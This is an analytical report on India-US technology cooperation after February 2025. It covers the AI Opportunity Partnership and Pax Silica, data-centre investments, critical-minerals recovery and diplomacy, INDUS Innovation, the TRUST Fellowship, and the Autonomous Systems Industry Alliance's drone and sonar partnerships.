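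Raja Mohan described Pax Silica as a practical coalition for securing the materials that chipmaking depends on, such as quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals. The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2026 that it was always more about AI, and saw it as a way to promote American technology. The founding declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. That count is crude evidence, but India's signing at an AI summit also fits Carnegie's reading. On that reading, Pax Silica has more in common with the roadmap, which was about American AI infrastructure from the start.

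Washington has a separate programme for selling that infrastructure, the American AI Exports Program. Trump ordered its creation in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited proposals from April 2026. Groups of American companies can offer complete packages of chips, servers, models and software. According to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit. A notice in the Federal Register describes a "menu" of packages that the government will promote to its partners, and companies do not need a particular foreign buyer to apply. The priority for credit could help with financing, one of the roadmap's four constraints, but India has to share the programme with every other partner.

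### The AI Opportunity Partnership

India and the United States signed the AI Opportunity Partnership on the same day, as an addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration. The text, as printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), has three priorities.

The first priority is regulation, on which the governments "pledge" to adopt rules that encourage innovation and investment. The second is the physical basis of AI. They plan to explore joint projects on energy, critical minerals and skilled workers, and to speed up the development of trusted semiconductor industries. The third is private enterprise, including cross-border venture capital, research partnerships and investment in data centres. The wording on the second and third is weaker, with verbs such as "plan", "seek" and "intend".

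The partnership explicitly refers to TRUST, "echoing the vision" of Trump and Modi under that initiative. The two governments want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and embrace the opportunity of AI. They describe failing to lead in AI, rather than AI's advancement, as "a significant risk facing the free world." NDTV's *India US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order* overstated this as the "greatest" risk.

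The 2025 joint statement did not contain this vision. It did not mention the risks of AI, but it did not criticise anyone for worrying about them. The vision's language is closer to Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which Kratsios later described in New Delhi as an effort to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

The table compares the partnership with what the roadmap was supposed to contain.

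| Promised in the roadmap | In the AI Opportunity Partnership |
| --- | --- |
| Constraints on financing | An aim to ease venture capital flows; no public finance and no sums |
| Constraints on building | A pledge on regulation and an intention to enable data-centre investment; no change to any approval procedure |
| Constraints on powering | Possible joint research to expand "reliable energy infrastructure"; no sites, fuels or capacity |
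| Constraints on connecting | Nothing on cables or networks |
| US-origin AI infrastructure | Cooperation on access to computing power and processors, without specifying American ones |
| Milestones and future actions | None |

The partnership names broad goals without diagnosing what stands in their way, so it is not a late version of the roadmap. The partnership's sentence on data centres, processors and AI applications repeats the 2025 joint statement almost word for word, but drops the phrases about "solving societal challenges" and "protections and controls". The emphasis had also moved. The infrastructure roadmap was the "central pillar" of TRUST, whereas IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* used that phrase for the new partnership's promises on regulation.

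Much of the text is not specific to India either. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, an undated declaration by several countries, shares its three-part structure and many of its sentences. The declaration leaves out TRUST and the "paralysis of fear", and includes a promise to explore joint exports of AI technology, including "trusted connectivity". Raja Mohan called the Indian agreement an "important turning point" and said Trump was "effectively upgrading India". That fairly describes the diplomatic mood, but the partnership grants India no new legal access to chips.

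India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met Helberg in Washington in April 2026, and they agreed to take forward work on Pax Silica, AI and critical minerals, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026). In July, seven months after the roadmap was supposed to have set out the next steps, a business group, USISPF (2026), published an account of its meeting with the Indian embassy. The account quotes the claim that the two countries were "now moving from principles to projects".

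### Data-centre investment

Private companies moved much faster. Google has broken ground on a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with a planned capacity of about a gigawatt. Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion over four years, centred on a large data centre in Hyderabad. Amazon has committed another $35 billion by 2030, and Meta has announced a 186-megawatt data centre in Gujarat with the Indian conglomerate Reliance.

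These projects are the kind of infrastructure the roadmap was meant to encourage, but there is no evidence that TRUST caused them. The three largest investors already had big operations in India. Jaishankar and Bean, who list the projects, say several benefited from Indian tax breaks, large subsidies, better infrastructure and more available energy. In February 2026 India also announced a 21-year tax moratorium for data centres. Some of these measures address problems discussed at the April 2025 meeting, though India had its own reasons to compete with countries such as Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand for investment.

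The clearest American contribution was probably the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their plans in the last three months of 2025, after the rule's 7 per cent limit had gone. None of them now has to fit its data centres in India, or those in Malaysia, under that limit.

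## Critical minerals, INDUS Innovation and the Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance since 2025

There is even less public information about the Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative, INDUS Innovation and the Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance (ASIA) than about the AI infrastructure roadmap. Trump and Modi did not put an agency in charge of any of the three in February 2025. The two governments have since signed agreements on minerals and defence, but almost no public documents mention these initiatives by name.

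### How mineral recovery works

The Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative concerns metals in material that heavy industry has already dug up or pumped out. Its main attraction is saving time, because a company that starts with waste can skip exploration and digging, although it still has to separate out the useful metals. Kumar and Kulkarni (2026), in *The real test of India–US critical minerals cooperation lies in the midstream*, estimated that new mining projects take 10 to 12 years to mature.

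The method depends on the industry. Oil and gas wells bring up salty water, some of which contains lithium. An operator can run the water through a material that captures the lithium, then wash the lithium off and turn it into a battery chemical. Burning coal removes the carbon and leaves the rare earths in the ash. Many of them sit inside glassy particles, so a plant usually needs strong acid or alkali to extract them. Acidic water draining from coal mines can also carry cobalt, which collects in the sludge when operators neutralise the water.

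Refineries use hot caustic soda to dissolve the aluminium in bauxite ore, leaving iron, titanium and most of the rare earths in a waste called red mud. To recover the rare earths, a plant would dissolve them in acid, separate them from the iron and other metals with solvents, and purify them into oxides.

Red mud typically contains between a few hundred grams and a little over a kilogram of rare earths per tonne, depending on the bauxite. If a fairly rich mud has one kilogram of rare earth oxides per tonne, and 15 per cent of that is oxides of neodymium and praseodymium, the two metals most used in strong magnets, each tonne holds 150 grams of these two oxides. According to Kumar and Kulkarni, the US government has guaranteed Lynas, an Australian rare earths company, a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for this material. At that price, the 150 grams would be worth $16.50, even with full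 recovery.

That does not pay for much processing. Red mud is strongly alkaline, so it uses up acid before the acid reaches the rare earths, and treating one tonne can take hundreds of kilograms of acid. The acid also dissolves iron, which the plant then has to remove. The main obstacle to profit is the cost of this processing for so little valuable metal.

Scandium, which strengthens aluminium alloys, is worth much more per gram, and a rich mud may contain about 100 grams of it per tonne. But the world market has been only tens of tonnes a year. A plant that treated a million tonnes of mud a year would handle some 100 tonnes of scandium, and its output would drive down the price.

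### The Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative since 2025

A limited search of the web and news reports found no publicly disclosed projects under the initiative. The page on TRUST from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes cooperation on recovery and recycling but does not mention a specific site, company or sum of money.

The closest thing to a project is some early scientific work on mining waste. Sandeep Pai and Jonathan Phillips of Duke University reported in Outlook Business (2026) that American scientists and Indian institutions had begun working together to find out whether the waste had commercial value. They were agreeing on how to collect samples, analysing them and testing beneficiation, which raises the share of useful mineral before chemical processing begins. A mineral recovery programme would probably start with these steps, but Pai and Phillips did not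 name the institutions or connect the work to the initiative.

Kumar and Kulkarni's recommendations suggest that the initiative had not got far. They wanted a formal system for joint research and technology transfer on coal waste, which they would have had little reason to request if the 2025 programme already provided one. They proposed to put this system under FORGE, a US-led minerals forum launched in February 2026, and to use TRUST for joint research on other subjects, such as sodium-ion batteries and magnets made from the light rare earths that India has in abundance.

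Both governments are also pursuing mineral recovery from waste at home. In January 2026 India's Ministry of Mines issued its first policy on tailings, the material left after mining companies extract what they want. It sets guidelines for finding and recovering critical minerals from mine dumps and older waste. The US Department of Energy has a $275 million programme for pilot plants that extract minerals from industrial waste and coal by-products, according to AL Circle's *DOE's $355m mineral revival plan launches, signalling a shift with caveats*. The department has also selected five coal-waste projects to share $75 million, according to AL Circle's *US DOE funds $75m to five projects to recover aluminium, rare earth*. These US programmes are domestic, so they are not results of the initiative with India.

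A gallium project in Western Australia is a better example of what the initiative could have produced, and India and the United States have announced nothing comparable. The American aluminium company Alcoa and JAGA, a joint venture between the Japanese government and the trading company Sojitz, plan to produce the metal, which is used in chips. Gallium occurs in bauxite and builds up in the caustic liquid that alumina refineries reuse. The partners signed a development agreement in August 2025 and had government financing commitments by October, including $200 million in cheap finance from Australia. Kumar and Kulkarni reported that the project could supply about a tenth of the world's gallium, though it had not reached commercial operation when they wrote in June 2026.

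### Minerals diplomacy in 2026

The two governments have been much more active in making general agreements on minerals. On 4 February 2026 Rubio hosted a ministerial meeting in Washington, which Jaishankar attended. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, counted 55 foreign delegations. Rubio launched FORGE, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, at the meeting, with South Korea as its first chair. Zee Business' *US launches global push to reduce supply chain risks* reported that FORGE replaces the Minerals Security Partnership. Trump and Modi's joint statement, issued about a year earlier, had named that partnership as one of the channels for promoting mineral investment.

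Pax Silica, which India joined later that month, also covers minerals and has a $250 million fund for extraction, processing, infrastructure and manufacturing. Kumar and Kulkarni thought the fund could help pay for processing plants shared by India and the United States, but they reported no Indian project that had received money from it.

Rubio and Jaishankar signed the main agreement between the two countries, a framework on mining and processing critical minerals and rare earths, on 26 May 2026. The Statesman's *India, US sign framework on critical minerals and rare earths* described it as a milestone in the vision that Trump and Modi set out in February 2025. The framework covers investment, recycling and the management of mineral scrap. Scrap usually means metal from used products and factory offcuts, which is much richer than industrial waste such as red mud or coal ash, so these provisions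 may not help with that waste.

It is unclear what either side must do under the framework, because its text does not appear to be public. *US, India establish framework for critical minerals partnership* reports that the US embassy did not give specific terms. The framework's title is almost the same as that of the Australian Government's *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing* (2025). It also matches an American template that has "[Country X]" in place of the partner's name, which Lithuania's government has put online as *Framework between the Government of the United States of America*. India probably signed a version of this template, in which the two governments "intend" to support mineral supply through coordinated investment and other economic policies.

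The four Quad countries released their own minerals framework on the same day. By July, India had mineral partnerships with 11 countries, including the United States, Mongolia and Peru, a junior foreign minister told parliament (*India Partners with 11 Nations for Critical Mineral Security*, 2026).

On 31 August the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, during a G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. They agreed to deepen cooperation on critical minerals. IANS's *India and US to deepen critical minerals ties* (2026) noted that the Indian finance ministry gave no details of the initiatives they might pursue. Sitharaman invited Bessent to continue the talks in New Delhi later in the year.

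Kumar and Kulkarni argued that this diplomacy would matter only if it led to processing plants. India and the United States together list 67 critical minerals, 44 of which are on both lists. Both countries import much of what they need in processed form, and neither produces significant quantities of refined rare earth metals. China showed the risk of this dependence in October 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earth processing equipment and magnet-making technology. It has suspended those controls but can bring them back.

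This shared weakness gives the two governments a good reason to cooperate, but it also means neither can simply supply what the other lacks. Pai and Phillips suggested that India could provide monazite, a rare earth mineral found in its coastal sands, along with workers and industrial capacity, while the United States provided technology and guaranteed purchases. They also suggested a partnership between India's state-owned company IREL and Vulcan Elements, an American magnet maker, but this has not gone beyond a proposal.

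Money is the other difficulty. India's National Critical Mineral Mission has 343 billion rupees (roughly $4 billion) for seven years, and the US government has put more than $30 billion into minerals. Private investors still hesitate to fund new processing plants because prices are unpredictable and buyers keep changing the purity they require. Kumar and Kulkarni recommended a joint fund to support plants in their first years, with payments tied to output and quality. Lynas needed extra financing in the early years of its Malaysian plant, which took nearly three years to reach 75 per cent of capacity.

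None of the public accounts of the framework signed in May 2026 mentions a specific plant, company or budget. It would have been reasonable to expect at least one of these by December, though not refined minerals.

### INDUS Innovation

Trump and Modi wanted INDUS Innovation to link companies, universities and investors in fields such as space and energy, as INDUS-X does in defence. They did not explain how the new programme would work, and INDUS-X may be hard to copy because it has the American and Indian defence ministries behind it. The Defense Innovation Unit's *India-U.S. Defense Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X)* describes advisory bodies and educational videos for companies, in addition to the network itself. More importantly, the two militaries can set a problem, pay the winners and perhaps buy the product. A start-up with a new battery or a better way to manage an electricity grid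 has no single customer like that, and may have to sell to power companies, state governments or private firms, each with different requirements. INDUS Innovation would therefore have needed its own sponsors and funding, and the joint statement provided neither.

A brief web search found no INDUS Innovation summit, competition or grant, although it could easily have missed a small event. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office puts "INDUS Innovation / INDUS X" under one heading and lists no activity for the new programme. Some civilian work may be going on under the older name.

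### The TRUST Fellowship

In September 2026, Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, announced a research exchange called the TRUST Fellowship at a Bengaluru reception for the 250th anniversary of American independence, according to Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026). It pays American postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty to spend 12 months at Indian institutions on joint projects in fields including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology.

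The fellowship's named donors, both Indian, are Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, who is giving through Pratithi Investments, and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, founder of the drug maker Biocon, who is giving through Mazumdar-Shaw Philanthropy. Their partners are the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Manipal Academy of Higher Education. The US mission calls the fellowship a public-private initiative, but the announcement does not mention a contribution from either government.

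The fellowship was not promised in February 2025 and is separate from INDUS Innovation, which was supposed to attract investment as well as connect researchers. It is probably small. The announcement does not include the number of fellows or the size of the stipend, and Gor said he hoped the programme would encourage "more leaders to step up", which would bring in more fellows. Unlike INDUS Innovation, the fellowship has donors, host institutions and a start date, with the first fellowships due to begin that month.

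### The Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance

Through ASIA, American and Indian companies were supposed to develop and produce uncrewed systems together, mainly maritime drones and defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Trump and Modi did not say whether the alliance would have members, staff or money. Outsiders could follow only the two company partnerships that the two leaders welcomed alongside it.

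The first partnership was between Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, and Mahindra, an Indian conglomerate best known for cars and tractors. Mahindra Group (2025) announced it on 19 February, six days after the summit. The companies planned to design and build modular underwater vehicles that a navy could deploy quickly for surveillance, surveying or reconnaissance, according to Naval Today's *Mahindra and Anduril to develop autonomous maritime systems and AI counter-UAS tech*.

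They also planned AI-enabled systems to detect and stop hostile drones, along with command-and-control software. Such software combines signals from radars and cameras, helps an operator decide whether an object is a threat, and sends its position to a jammer or interceptor. AI is useful because small drones are easy to mistake for birds and may arrive in large numbers.

The second partnership, between L3Harris and the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, was for active towed arrays, which ships use to find submarines. A ship pulls a long cable of underwater microphones behind it, away from the noise of its own engines. Unlike a passive array, which only listens, an active one also sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, so it can find a quiet submarine, but the pulses can give away the ship's position. L3Harris already sells an active system light enough for small vessels and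 able to work with sonobuoys and helicopter sonar, which it describes in *Low-Frequency Active Towed Sonar*. The company does not say there whether the Indian version would be based on this system.

Several searches on ASIA and the four companies found no contract, factory or delivery from either partnership by December 2026. Defence companies often keep development work private, so there may have been unannounced progress.

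Other companies have reached deals of the kind ASIA was supposed to encourage. In August 2026 the American firm Powerus gave India's Paras Defence exclusive rights to make and sell its Guardian drone interceptors in India, in return for a licence fee and a share of the profits. The Indian Army had asked companies in February for information on up to 45 drone interception systems, but it has not selected the Guardian, according to Prokerala's *Foreign anti-drone technology enters India as armed forces seek kinetic interceptors* (2026). The article does not connect the deal to ASIA.

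Some of the joint statement's other defence promises have moved further. The two defence ministers signed a new ten-year framework on 31 October 2025, as planned, despite the ongoing tariff dispute. The US Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) describes it as the defining document of the defence relationship. Open Magazine's *India-US defence ties* (2026) reports that by September 2026 about 600 soldiers from each country were training with drones and autonomous systems at the annual Yudh Abhyas exercise. This cooperation does not involve building the systems.

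The Javelin anti-tank missile is the most useful comparison with ASIA, because Trump and Modi also wanted India to help produce it. In August 2026 Tata Advanced Systems signed a memorandum with the missile's American makers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, to explore a final assembly plant in India. Factories in Alabama and Arizona would send kits and guidance electronics for Indian workers to assemble. The memorandum came later than the leaders had hoped and does not guarantee a factory. But according to The Pioneer's *Major defence push* (2026), the Indian Army had agreed to buy Javelins only days earlier. Neither of the partnerships announced with ASIA has a publicly known order.
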